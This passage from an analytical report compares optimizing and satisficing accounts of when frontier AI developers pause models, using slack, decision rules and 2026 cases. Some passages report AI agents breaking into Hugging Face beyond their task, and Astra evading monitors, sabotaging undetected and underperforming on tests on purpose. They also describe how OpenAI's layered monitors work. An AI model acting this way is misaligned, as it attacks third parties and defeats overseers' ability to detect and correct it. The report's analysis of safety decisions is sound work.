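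A waiting period removes one obstacle to stopping, because the delay happens without anyone having to raise an alarm or persuade a research leader. But it also ends automatically, so if safety tests take 20 days, a 14-day wait will end before the results are in. The studies of drug approvals suggest that staff may rush to finish by day 14. The developer could avoid this by making 14 days the minimum and letting research with the new model begin only after someone has approved the test results.

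## Does spare money, computing power and staff make a stop more likely?

A stop always uses up money, computing power, staff time or part of a lead over rivals. A developer with plenty of organizational slack, or spare resources, can absorb that loss, but it can also use the same resources to go faster.

### What counts as slack

In *On the Measurement of Organizational Slack* (1981), L. J. Bourgeois defined slack as a cushion of actual or potential resources that lets an organization adapt to pressure and start changes of its own. Two years later, Bourgeois and Jitendra Singh distinguished forms of slack by how easily managers can use it. Available slack is unused, like cash in the bank. Recoverable slack is absorbed in operations, such as extra staff in a department, and managers have to reorganize to free it. Potential slack is what the firm could still obtain from outside by borrowing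 or selling shares.

Slack makes it easier for a firm to absorb a delay. Suppose two developers would each lose $2 billion if a launch slipped by three months. One has $50 billion in the bank, and the other needs the launch revenue to repay a loan. In Cyert and March's account, the richer developer is more likely to wait, because it can pay the sales staff's bonuses and still give the safety team its three months, without anyone having to decide which matters more. A firm that acted as a single optimizer and could borrow freely would make the same choice in both cases, because the delay costs the same.

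Slack also pays for projects that nobody has to justify. When money is short, a researcher must persuade others that an expensive project is worth funding. In a rich company, the researcher may get the money without having to do so, whether for a study of how models deceive people or for a huge and risky training run. The economist Michael Jensen argued in 1986 that managers with spare cash tend to waste it, and pointed to oil companies that kept exploring for oil when the returns no longer covered the cost. He recommended debt as a remedy, because managers would have to spend the cash on interest payments. A developer that followed his advice would waste less, but it would also find it harder to delay a release because it would still owe interest.

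### Evidence from other industries

Nitin Nohria and Ranjay Gulati tested both effects in *Is Slack Good or Bad for Innovation?* (1996). They surveyed managers of 264 departments in the foreign subsidiaries of two multinational companies. To measure slack, they asked how much output would suffer if the department lost 10 percent of its budget, or if its staff had to spend 10 percent of their time on unrelated work. The smaller the expected effect, the more slack the department had.

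They found that innovation first rose with slack and then fell. If S is slack, the curve has this form, where b and c are positive:

Innovation = a + bS − cS²

Innovation peaks when slack, S, equals b / 2c. The proposed explanation is that slack encourages experiments but weakens discipline, so departments with too much of it keep bad projects going. The study relied on managers' own estimates in only two companies and measured innovation, not safety. Still, if the explanation is right, a very rich developer may be worse than a moderately rich one at ending a project that has gone wrong.

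Greve's *A Behavioral Theory of R&D Expenditures and Innovations* (2003) examined research spending and product launches separately at large Japanese shipbuilders from the 1970s to the 1990s. Firms with more slack spent more on research, as did firms whose performance was below their aspiration levels. Firms that were performing well launched fewer new products. Slack therefore seems to increase research, while poor performance leads firms to release the resulting products.

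By inference, a developer that has plenty of money and is falling behind would be the most likely to release something risky, because it would have many unreleased projects and a reason to release them. But the study can't show how such a firm would treat a safety warning, and Gaba and Greve's research on airlines shows that richer firms don't always respond more strongly to one.

### What the developers have

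Anthropic disclosed its accounts when it prepared to sell shares to the public. OpenAI's figures are less certain because they come from investors who spoke to the press. The Chinese business outlet Yicai relayed them in August 2026 and reported that some shareholders were disappointed that OpenAI was growing more slowly than Anthropic.

| Company and quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Operating result |
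|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, January to March | $5.7 billion | Loss of $9.3 billion |
| OpenAI, April to June | $6.7 billion | Loss of $12.3 billion |
| Anthropic, April to June | $11.6 billion | Profit of $1.0 billion |
| Anthropic, July to September | $17.0 billion | Loss of $0.6 billion |

Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that Anthropic had $146.6 billion available on September 30, including an unused credit line. Its operating expenses that quarter were $17.5 billion. At that rate, the company could have paid its expenses for about two years with no revenue. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculated that it had raised $141 billion and still held $131 billion, so it had spent only about $10 billion of its investors' money.

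The share sale in November added much more. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) put the proceeds at $81 billion, the largest initial public offering on record. Two days before its shares began trading on November 19, Anthropic had planned a slightly smaller sale. Its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) lists 825 million shares and an option for 123.75 million more, which would have raised about $79 billion at the final price of $83. Anthropic itself was selling 97 percent of the 825 million shares, so nearly all that money would go to the company rather than to earlier shareholders.

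Anthropic had promised to spend about $895.4 billion, almost all of it on computing, which is six times what it had available in September. Some of the payments run until 2045, and $213.8 billion of the total depends on conditions or can be terminated, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026). The other $680 billion or so is closer to a fixed obligation. Anthropic can meet it only if its revenue keeps growing, so the contracts that secure its future computing power also make it harder for the company to go without sales for long.

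### Rich in cash, short of machines and time

Companies can't quickly turn money into computing power, because data centers take years to plan and build. A company that needs machines sooner has to rent what is available. Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on short-term computing in the third quarter, equal to 29 percent of its revenue. It told investors that this capacity "currently costs significantly more" than under its multi-year contracts (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). This expense and a $2.0 billion charge for matching employees' donations to charity were the main reasons for the quarter's loss.

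The shortage of computing power affects different kinds of stop differently. If Anthropic postpones a training run, it can presumably use those machines to serve customers and rent fewer extra machines at high prices, which makes the postponement cheaper. But to test a model for longer or watch it more closely, it needs machines that are already in use.

Some machines are also unsuitable for dangerous work. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI required stronger isolation for the computers on which it trains and tests its most capable models. OpenAI reported in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, that a significant number of tasks involving its Astra model were still on hold until staff could move them to secure systems. It was moving safety and alignment research first. OpenAI could have faced this delay even with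 twice as many computers, because it lacked secure systems and the engineering work to create them.

A lead over rivals is the scarcest form of slack and doesn't appear in any accounts. According to Amodei, American developers are only a few months apart from each other and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. A six-week delay would use up about half of a three-month lead but less than a quarter of a six-month one. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. If so, a developer that delays for six weeks now loses roughly as much progress as it would have lost in twelve weeks then.

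### What safety work takes

OpenAI estimated in August that monitoring takes roughly 20 percent of the inference compute being monitored, which is the computing power models use to produce output. The estimate doesn't apply to all of OpenAI's computing power, because the monitoring rules that followed the Hugging Face attack cover only certain work, though OpenAI has extended them to all use of Astra with tools. A spokesperson said the figure reflects the computing power that monitoring takes from internal research, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. OpenAI also said the amount varies substantially by task.

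The system is designed to save computing power. Simple detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every step and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. Only those investigators examine the full sequence of the model's actions, so the checks that use the most computing power run on a small part of the work.

Suppose a developer has 30 units of computing power for research that needs monitoring. If it also has 6 spare units, it can monitor everything and carry on as before. If it has none, the research and its monitoring must fit into the same 30 units:

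x + 0.2x = 30, so x = 25

The research shrinks by a sixth. Both cases have the same monitoring, but only in the second does it take machines from a research team, which gives that team a reason to argue for less monitoring.

Safety work also requires staff. On November 30, Amodei announced that in recent months Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, with no date for their return. Most came from the teams that train models and run them for customers. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the company was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders.

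These people were probably not idle, so the transfers are better evidence of changed priorities than of slack. But the timing may have made the choice easier, because postponing Anthropic's next pretraining run left some of the people who would have worked on it with less to do. A delay can create slack by freeing staff in one team for another that badly needs them. How useful the transferred staff will be by January is less clear, since an expert in pretraining may have a lot to learn about security.

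### Do investors leave any slack to use?

Some critics argue that developers don't really have this slack. Staying at the frontier costs so much that only investors and large technology companies can pay for it, and they expect profits in return. If they suspected that a developer might refuse to release a model that had cost billions, they would give their money and computing power to a less scrupulous rival. A developer that initially cared about safety would then have to act like a profit-maximizer or fall behind.

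This resembles an older argument by Armen Alchian and Milton Friedman, who thought competition would eliminate firms that failed to maximize profit, whatever their managers intended. But this takes time, and slack lets a firm survive longer. A company with two years of expenses in the bank can make many unprofitable choices before it runs out of money. It could lose its place at the frontier much sooner, so the argument is more convincing for long stops than for short ones.

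*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a chapter in the Harvard Law Review, argues that ordinary shareholders are a lesser threat because OpenAI and Anthropic designed their governance to limit their influence. The greater danger, it argues, comes from "superstakeholders", the employees and technology suppliers that a developer can't do without and that also have a stake in its future profits. When OpenAI's board fired Altman in November 2023, employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, which was both an investor and a supplier. Altman was back within days, and most of the directors who had fired him left.

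Anthropic is well protected against ordinary shareholders. The founders' special share carries 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters, the Long-Term Benefit Trust can elect a majority of the board, and the law requires directors to balance profit against the company's public purpose. These protections don't prevent a supplier from demanding tough terms, and Anthropic has committed about $121.3 billion to the cloud business of Google, which is also a competitor. Employees could push for or against a stop. Some own shares that a stop might make less valuable, but the employees who spoke to Mills wanted their companies to be more careful.

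Anthropic had also warned investors in its prospectus that safety measures might slow its progress and revenue growth, and disclosed that it had already delayed pretraining a new model by more than a month to protect against theft, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026). People who objected to such delays could choose not to invest.

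When Amodei announced the six-week delay, Anthropic's share price rose 15.9 percent in a day, to $106.45. It should have fallen if investors punished every sacrifice for safety. The rise is good evidence that the delay did not cause a panic, but poor evidence that investors liked it, because there were other reasons to buy. 정 (2026), in *AI 개발속도 늦춰도 앤트로픽 16% 급등⋯뉴욕증시 동반 상승*, a report for the Korean news site iNews24, notes that other AI shares also rose that day, with Google's parent company Alphabet up 7.4 percent. Anthropic's shares had fallen below their offer price the week before, so some buyers were probably looking for a bargain. Reuters had also reported that Anthropic had found weaknesses in encryption designed to withstand quantum computers, which may have impressed investors.

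OpenAI's pauses that summer are in some ways a harder test, because the company was losing billions and its shareholders were already complaining. It could still pause as long as investors kept covering its losses, which is potential slack in Bourgeois and Singh's sense. It also had other models nearly ready. Altman expected to release new ones soon and thought the pause would affect only later releases.

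Investors evidently leave developers enough slack for a stop of several weeks that doesn't interrupt sales. Nobody has tested whether investors would tolerate a stop that lasted a year or took a popular model off the market. Mowshowitz concluded from Anthropic's first filing that the company would not slow down unless the whole industry did, and that its business plan depended on using AI to build better AI. The November delay counts against the first conclusion, but six weeks is too short to refute it.

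### Keeping slack for safety

A company's general wealth does not guarantee that safety work will get the resources it needs, because every team can make a claim on it. In July 2023, OpenAI promised that over four years it would give 20 percent of the computing power it had secured so far to a new team working on the control of superhuman AI. In May 2024, the month OpenAI dissolved the team, Fortune cited people familiar with the matter who said that the team had never received close to that amount and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests.

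A more reliable reserve would consist of whatever is scarce. For Anthropic in late 2026, secure machines, engineers who already know the monitoring systems, and a few unassigned weeks in the release schedule would probably help more than another billion dollars. The developer would have to state the size of the reserve in units that someone can check, such as machine-hours per month. The head of safety would need the authority to use it without asking the teams that want it for something else.

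Keeping machines idle for the safety team is expensive, and managers will be tempted to take them back after a few months without an emergency. A developer could avoid most of that waste by running research on them that can stop at an hour's notice and resume later. This works only if the researchers agree in advance to give up the machines. Otherwise, the safety team will have to negotiate for them during an emergency.

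## How do the two models' predictions differ at a capability threshold?

A developer with spare machines and staff loses less by stopping, so the single-optimizer model, like the behavioral theory, predicts that it will stop more readily. An observer can tell the two apart only in situations where they predict different decisions. Such situations are easier to find once each model is written as an explicit rule.

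### The optimizer's rule

Suppose a finished model has reached a capability threshold, and the developer can either release it now or delay it to make it safer. Let G be the gain from releasing the model, L the loss if it causes a serious accident, and C the cost of the delay. The probability of an accident is p₀ if the developer releases the model now and p₁ if it delays. The expected value of each option is:

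Release now: G − p₀L

Delay: G − C − p₁L

G appears in both lines and cancels out when one is subtracted from the other. Delay is the better option when:

(p₀ − p₁) × L > C

A single optimizer therefore delays release when the resulting fall in the probability of an accident, multiplied by the loss from an accident, exceeds the value lost by waiting. A high risk that delay can't reduce is not a reason to delay, but it may be a reason never to release the model. Never releasing is the best choice when releasing now and releasing later both have negative expected value.

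A delay reduces the developer's sales and its lead over rivals, and leaves staff idle. The value of a lead is hard to estimate, because a short pause may do little harm while a longer one lets a rival overtake. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) simulates a race in which the leader is six months ahead. If the leader pauses alone and uses the time for safety research, it has about 12 months before the follower overtakes it. The simulated chance of a global catastrophe is then 29 percent, compared with 2.3 percent if both sides pause for three years. These figures depend on assumptions about how fast AI will improve.

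A developer's decision also depends on whose losses it counts. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two competing AI firms and assumes that a disaster costs each firm only its own future profits. Such a firm can optimize perfectly and still take risks that everyone else would consider reckless. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) divides the obstacle to slowing down into impatience for profits, danger that falls on others, and the contest itself.

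*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses a simple model of teams competing to build the first powerful AI to show that a race gives developers more to lose by delaying. Each team has a capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, which is also the probability that its AI works without causing a disaster. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, so precautions put a team at a disadvantage. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. If all the teams know each other's capabilities, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6 and accepts a 40 percent chance of disaster. The runner-up could win only by choosing a safety level below 0.3, which would be worth less to it than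 the 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 it expects if the leader wins. A smaller lead or greater enmity makes the leader less careful, and extra teams usually increase the danger. All these teams are optimizers, so a developer's decision to reduce safety in a race is not by itself evidence for the behavioral theory.

### The behavioral rule

A developer that follows the behavioral theory goes through these steps:

1. Test the model on the scheduled date.
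2. Compare the result with the safety standard.
3. If the model passes, release it.
4. If it fails, look for a fix close to the failure, test again, and look further away if nearby fixes don't work.
5. Stop only if the search fails.

The developer can follow these steps without ever estimating L or C.

Wall programmed a version of the search in step 4. The simulated managers first examine options that differ from the current one in one respect, then options that differ in two, and so on.

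Researchers have tested some of these steps much more than others. *Structuring the situation* (2023), a review of research on organizational goals, counts well over 200 studies of how firms respond to missed targets, but most concern profitability. It calls the evidence that firms start searching near the problem "remarkably limited", apart from studies of narrow goals such as market share and safety, where the place to look is obvious. Nearby search also tends to be more efficient, so an optimizer might begin there too. One finding that fits the theory is that pharmaceutical companies move from nearby to more distant search when their research is going slowly.

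Safety frameworks can combine the two rules. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one under which the developer stops development if a model reaches a "critical" level of risk and the developer can't reduce it. Below that level, the developer considers both risks and benefits. The fixed limit is what a satisficer would set, but the framework leaves room for an optimizer's comparison in all other cases. An outsider couldn't tell from reading it which rule the staff mostly use.

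### The same numbers under both rules

In this invented example, an accident would cost 1,000, a delay would cost 20, and the developer's standard allows a risk of at most 5 percent. The AI model is worth releasing eventually in every case.

| Case | Risk now | Risk after delay | Expected loss avoided by delay | Optimizer | Satisficer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4% | 1% | 30 | Waits | Releases |
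| B | 6% | 4.5% | 15 | Releases | Stops |
| B, after a rival releases at 8% risk | 6% | 4.5% | 15 | Releases | Releases |

In case A, the delay lowers the risk of an accident by three percentage points. That reduction is worth 30, more than the 20 lost by waiting, so the optimizer waits. The satisficer releases the model at once because the 4 percent risk already meets the standard. In case B, the delay is worth only 15, so the optimizer releases a model with a 6 percent chance of an accident. The satisficer holds it back until the risk falls to 4.5 percent.

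Suppose a rival then releases a model with a risk of 8 percent, and the developer's standard moves halfway toward that level, from 5 to 6.5 percent, as a social aspiration would. The model in case B now passes and the satisficer releases it, although it is as dangerous as before. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) warns of a similar drift in actual policies. Most safety frameworks judge a new model by how much it adds to the dangers of existing models, which can encourage a "gradual normalization of intolerable risks".

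An optimizer may also respond to the rival, but only if the rival changes a quantity in its decision rule. If the rival's release raised the cost of delay from 20 to 35, the optimizer would release the model in case A too. The satisficer's standard can change even if the cost of delay stays at 20.

Routines can therefore make a developer more cautious than an optimizer when the risk is above the standard and delay does little to reduce it. They can also make it less cautious if the risk is already below the standard but a delay would reduce it a lot at little loss to the developer.

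Drug approval shows how a fixed standard can be too strict in some cases and too loose in others. By convention, a clinical trial may have at most a 2.5 percent chance of making a useless drug look effective. In *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) calculated which limit would minimize the expected harm to patients from both wrong approvals and wrong rejections. The conventional limit was far too strict for pancreatic cancer, which is usually fatal and had no existing therapy in their analysis. The best limit there was about 24 to 28 percent. For prostate cancer, the best limit was 1.2 to 1.5 percent, so the conventional one was too loose.

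A developer may still have reason to keep its fixed standards, because the optimizer's decision in case A depends on the estimated loss. If the company would bear only 600 of the 1,000 and ignored the rest, the delay would be worth 18 to it, and it would release the model. An executive who wanted to launch could reach the same result by arguing that an accident would be less serious than the safety team thinks. That argument would be hard to disprove, but anyone can see that 6 percent exceeds a fixed standard of 5 percent.

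### When a stop comes and how long it lasts

An optimizer will often stop earlier than a developer that waits for a failed test. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, modeled an 18-month period in which AI goes from automating software engineering to outperforming top experts at almost everything. A pause gives researchers time to learn how to make later models safer, but the models that already exist remain dangerous in the meantime. The value of a month's pause is:

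m × A − w

Here m is the safety knowledge gained in a month, A is all the danger still ahead, and w is the monthly danger from existing models. In Gan's scenario, a pause helps most at the beginning. After about 16 months, it does more harm than good because the existing models are already dangerous and little future danger remains for new knowledge to reduce.

The best time to begin a year-long pause can also come later, around month 9, if stronger models make safety research three times as productive and half of what researchers learn at the start is useless by the end. The scenario relies on forecasters' judgments, including a 75 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed, so the direction of these results is more useful than the dates.

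Under the behavioral rule, a developer pauses after a model fails a scheduled test and the search for a fix also fails. For a finished model, this will usually happen shortly before the planned release. By then, according to Gan's reasoning, much of the benefit of pausing may be gone.

The two rules also differ on how long a stop should last. Bostrom (2026) calculated in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* how long humanity should wait before launching an AI far more capable than people, given that many people will die of disease and old age in the meantime. If the initial risk is low, it is usually best to launch at once. Otherwise, the best delay is longest when safety work progresses at a moderate to slow pace, because very fast progress soon makes further waiting unnecessary and very slow progress reduces the risk too little to justify waiting.

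A developer with a fixed standard behaves differently. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the developer decides once a month, the risk is 8 percent, an accident would cost 1,000, each month of delay costs 15, and the standard is again 5 percent.

| Share of the remaining risk removed each month | Optimizer waits | Satisficer waits |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 months | 5 months |
| 50% | 2 months | 1 month |
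| 90% | 1 month | 1 month |

When work removes only a tenth of the risk each month, the first month is worth 8 and costs 15, so the optimizer releases the model immediately. The satisficer waits five months for the risk to fall below 5 percent. When work halves the risk every month, the satisficer releases the model at 4 percent, but the optimizer waits another month because going from 4 to 2 percent is worth 20, more than the month's cost of 15.

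If the satisficer keeps its standard, it pauses longest when pausing achieves the least. Simon's idea that aspiration levels fall when satisfactory options are hard to find suggests that it might instead lower the standard after a few months without a satisfactory fix.

### Responses to rivals

Firms that optimize can also restrain one another. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms choose at every moment how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a steady speed. The danger begins when the more advanced firm's AI gets ahead of safety research. In their "pacing equilibrium", the leader moves a chosen distance ahead of safety research, then pauses until safety research or its rival catches up. A firm that is behind always races. If the two firms are level, both pause when they are not too far ahead of safety research.

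In the single-optimizer model, firms race when the technology's danger is low, and racing is no longer an equilibrium when the danger is high. In between, firms can either race or pace themselves, depending on what each expects the other to do. Two industries with identical risks and costs could therefore behave in opposite ways, and both would be consistent with the model.

Fudenberg and Koh also found that pacing is harder to sustain when firms can hide new capabilities for a while, because a firm that abandons it can build a bigger lead before its rival reacts. Armstrong and colleagues had concluded nearly the opposite, that teams generally take more risks when they know more about each other's capabilities. The results probably differ because Armstrong and colleagues' teams choose a safety level once, while Fudenberg and Koh's firms can watch each other and respond. Frontier developers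 release models repeatedly, so Fudenberg and Koh's model is the better guide on this point.

An experiment suggests that people in a race pay more attention to their rivals than to the size of the risk. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), 338 people played companies competing in pairs. In each round, a player could develop safely and move one step, or develop unsafely, move one and a half steps and earn more money. The player who got furthest won a prize. But the more often winners had chosen the unsafe option, the more likely they were to lose all their earnings. The maximum probability of this loss was 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group.

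Players who optimized should have been more careful when the maximum was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent. The researchers' analysis of a simplified version of the game predicts a change of strategy between those levels. But the researchers found no significant difference between them in how often people chose the unsafe option. People were more likely to choose it after their opponent had, and tended to choose it more when they were behind.

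These results fit the behavioral theory, but they are weak evidence about companies. The players were individuals recruited online, and a setback hurt only the player. The researchers had planned to test the effects of risk level and players' attitudes to risk, and looked at the effects of rivals only after those tests found no effect. Copying an opponent can also be a sensible strategy in a repeated game, so an optimizer might do it.

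### An optimizer with poor information

The optimizer in these examples knows every probability and cost. A real one would have to guess them, so it might act much like a satisficer and could have good reasons to use a fixed standard.

*A simple model of AGI deployment risk* derives one. Humanity can launch a powerful AI now or wait while researchers make it safer, but every year of waiting carries a risk of extinction from other causes, which the AI could prevent. If h is that yearly risk and k is the yearly rate at which the danger of launching falls, the best policy is to launch once the danger is no higher than:

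h / (h + k)

With h at 0.1 percent and k at 10 percent, the limit is about 1 percent. A government that feared for its own survival and put h at 1 percent would accept a danger of 9 percent. Each policy looks like a satisficer's rule because the decision-maker waits until the danger falls below a fixed number, but an optimizer would recalculate that number whenever h or k changed.

In *Search and Satisficing*, Caplin, Dean and Martin used this difference to test why people satisfice. They asked students to pick the largest of 10, 20 or 40 sums of money, each written as a string of additions and subtractions. The students missed the best option 38 percent of the time. Most of them satisficed, but satisficing is also the best strategy for someone who finds arithmetic tiring, so the result didn't show whether they were optimizing.

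In another version, the computer paid students for whichever option they had selected at a random moment within two minutes. Searching became less worthwhile as time passed, so an optimizer would have accepted less and less. The researchers found no evidence that the students did so, which suggests they were using a rule of thumb. But there was some evidence that the students settled for less in this version overall, as an optimizer would, so the rule was not completely rigid.

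The same test could work for an AI developer. Suppose a model that used to answer questions can now control customers' computers, so an accident would do ten times as much damage. An optimizing developer would tighten its standard for release even if the model's test scores stayed the same. Under the behavioral theory, the developer would probably keep its standard until the model failed a test, an accident happened or a rival changed its own standard.

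Revisions made shortly before a launch need a similar check, because a poorly informed optimizer might also wait until then to examine its standards. But new information should sometimes show that a standard is too loose. If outsiders can reliably predict that a developer will loosen its standards before launches, new information is unlikely to be the reason, because an optimizer that knew as much as the outsiders would have loosened them already.

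The predictions below are inferences from the two models. The last column gives the answer for an optimizer that has to rely on rough estimates.

| Question | Single optimizer | Behavioral theory | Would a poorly informed optimizer share the behavioral prediction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers a stop? | Any news that makes delay worth more than it costs | A failed test or visible accident, once nearby fixes have failed | Partly. It would rely on tests but also act on other news. |
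| When does the stop fall? | When delay does the most good for its cost, often early | After a scheduled test, usually shortly before release | Yes, if nobody can judge the danger before the test. |
| How long does it last? | Until further delay would cost more than it saves | Until the model meets the standard or the standard changes | Partly. It might use a fixed standard but would reset it when the stakes changed. |
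| How does the developer respond to rivals? | It reacts to changes in its lead or in the total risk. | It moves its standard toward theirs, even if its lead and the total risk are unchanged. | Partly. A rival's release without harm is some evidence that a similar model is safe. |
| How does it respond to slack? | Not at all, if it can borrow freely | It can stop more easily, but may also start riskier projects. | Yes, if lenders know too little to lend it what it needs. |
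| How does it respond to small changes in risk? | It changes its decision only if they tip the balance of costs and benefits. | It ignores them unless the result crosses the standard. | Yes, if its tests are too imprecise to detect them. |
| Do standards move before deadlines? | Only if new information happens to arrive then | Yes, and they mostly loosen | Partly. It might review them late but would sometimes tighten them. |

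Stopping after an AI model fails a test is consistent with both the optimizer model and the behavioral theory, so it does little to distinguish them. If a developer delayed an AI model that had met every standard because a few more weeks would make it much safer, that would be better evidence for the optimizer. Better evidence for the behavioral theory would be a developer holding back an AI model because of a narrow failure, when the delay was expensive and barely reduced the risk. In either case, an outsider would need to know what staff thought a delay would achieve before they made the decision, because people can easily justify a decision with a calculation made afterwards.

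## What did developers do in 2026 when they met thresholds or incidents?

OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped or restricted work on advanced models several times in 2026. Most of these stops followed an accident or a worrying test result, but Anthropic says it delayed one training run without any incident to prompt it. Outsiders can't see what the companies' leaders expected each stop to achieve, so they have to judge it by what prompted it, how much work it covered, how long it lasted and what ended it.

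### Anthropic holds back Mythos

In April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but didn't release it to the public. The news site Claw Times attributed the decision to the model's ability to find security flaws on its own. Anthropic instead gave the model to selected organizations through Project Glasswing, a program to help them secure their software. On June 9 it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. Anthropic therefore withheld this class of model from the public for about two months. Constantin's figure of four months may include time before the April announcement.

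Both models of decision-making can explain the hold. For an optimizer, the delay was useful because attackers couldn't later use the flaws that defenders fixed before June. For a satisficer, restricting access was a nearby fix that preserved most of the launch, and general release followed once Anthropic had a safeguard it considered good enough.

That same week, Axios published a headline suggesting that OpenAI was also staggering the release of a new model, then corrected it, according to Claw Times. OpenAI was giving selected partners a cybersecurity product, not holding back a model. Since February, it had run a pilot program that gave vetted organizations more permissive models for defensive work, so it already had a procedure for restricted access when it needed one that summer.

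### OpenAI pauses training after the Hugging Face attack

OpenAI missed several warnings before it discovered on July 20 that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. It first stopped its most advanced models from running anywhere in its research clusters where they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It fairly quickly restored a more limited way to execute code, then reviewed each type of work to decide whether it could safely resume.

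The company also paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error to earn a reward, on the latest models it intended to release. According to Kahn's *OpenAI pauses training a second time* (2026), this pause began in late July and lasted two weeks. It would therefore have ended in early August, but OpenAI didn't announce it until August 18. ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026) reported that day that OpenAI "would pause" some training, although the company's post describes a pause that was already over.

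OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold for longer. Meanwhile, it trained smaller models to check their behavior and test its safeguards. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that a large run for future versions of its Astra model restarted on August 28, after the company put new safety and security requirements in place. If that hold began with the others in late July, it lasted about five weeks. Some smaller experimental runs were still paused on September 1.

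The trigger fits the behavioral theory well. An optimizer would also have raised its estimate of the risk after the attack, but it would already have had reason to act in May or June, when some of OpenAI's staff knew that agents were behaving strangely. The restart is more ambiguous, because OpenAI made its riskiest run wait longest, as an optimizer would, but let each type of work resume once that work met the new requirements, as a satisficer would.

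### Astra reaches OpenAI's highest threshold

On the night of August 6, OpenAI concluded from several days of tests that it could not rule out "Critical" hacking ability in Astra. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Under the company's Preparedness Framework, a model reaches this threshold if it can find flaws unknown to the makers of many well-protected systems and build working attacks on them, all without human help. A model also reaches it if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets, given only a general goal. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk* that OpenAI had rated no earlier model above "High", the next level down.

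OpenAI paused only the internal Astra activities that did not meet its new security controls, and extended its monitoring to every use of Astra as an agent. It also told the White House that it planned to delay the release, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reported on August 10 that the company said it would still release Astra eventually.

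On September 1, OpenAI confirmed that Astra met the Critical threshold. The model had scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a test of building attacks from known flaws. OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen the answers during training, so it built another test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. Astra did far better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol, the company's best model until then, and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led tests, it also broke out of a well-protected browser and took full control of a well-protected operating system.

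OpenAI released the model on September 3, two days after confirming that it was Critical and 27 days after announcing that it might be. The company kept the most advanced hacking abilities restricted, at first to a small group of testers.

The threshold caused only part of the delay. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the release had slipped by some weeks "because everything was paused after Hugging Face", and that OpenAI then took extra time to make sure the launch was safe. The training pause also began before OpenAI announced any suspicion that Astra was Critical, and Astra wasn't involved in the attack. The accident therefore stopped more kinds of work than the threshold did.

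### Did OpenAI follow its framework?

The framework required OpenAI to have safeguards both while developing a Critical model and before releasing one. OpenAI says it met both requirements. Its *Safety overview* (2026) lists stricter isolation, encryption of saved copies of the model, monitoring of everything its agents did, and an alignment test that a model must pass before staff can use it.

The requirement for safeguards during development is hard to meet in time. On August 7, OpenAI had to pause some Astra work that did not meet the new controls, so staff had presumably been doing that work without them. Nobody knows when during training Astra reached the threshold. If a developer waits for a test result before adding safeguards, a dangerous model will always run without them for some period. To avoid this, the developer has to apply safeguards before it expects to need them.

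The condition for release is also hard for outsiders to check. OpenAI had to conclude that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, but its September 1 post gives no numerical threshold for that phrase. The post does include test results. When tested with jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting around a model's safeguards, Astra refused 91.5 percent of forbidden hacking requests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Separate filters might have caught some of the requests Astra did not refuse. In a simulation based on the Hugging Face attack, GPT-5.6 Sol without its usual safeguards targeted systems outside its task in 56 percent of tests, while Astra never did.

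Astra did worse than GPT-5.6 Sol in one respect: it was less likely to reveal misconduct in its written reasoning, which OpenAI's monitors read. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on tests without being detected, and it sometimes carried out sabotage undetected. OpenAI released it anyway, arguing that Astra was less likely to break safety rules in the first place.

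One would expect this if OpenAI had a minimum standard for protection against hacking but none for how easily it could monitor a model. But an optimizer could have made the same choice if it thought better behavior more than made up for weaker monitoring. OpenAI's stated argument is closer to the optimizer's.

The behavioral theory predicts that standards loosen before deadlines, and OpenAI's rating of Astra counts against this. Two days before release, OpenAI rated the model Critical, the highest level, although a company that wanted to protect its launch could have found reasons to rate it High. But OpenAI's framework allows the release of a Critical model once safeguards are sufficient, so the rating didn't prevent the launch. Any loosening would more likely have affected what counted as sufficient.

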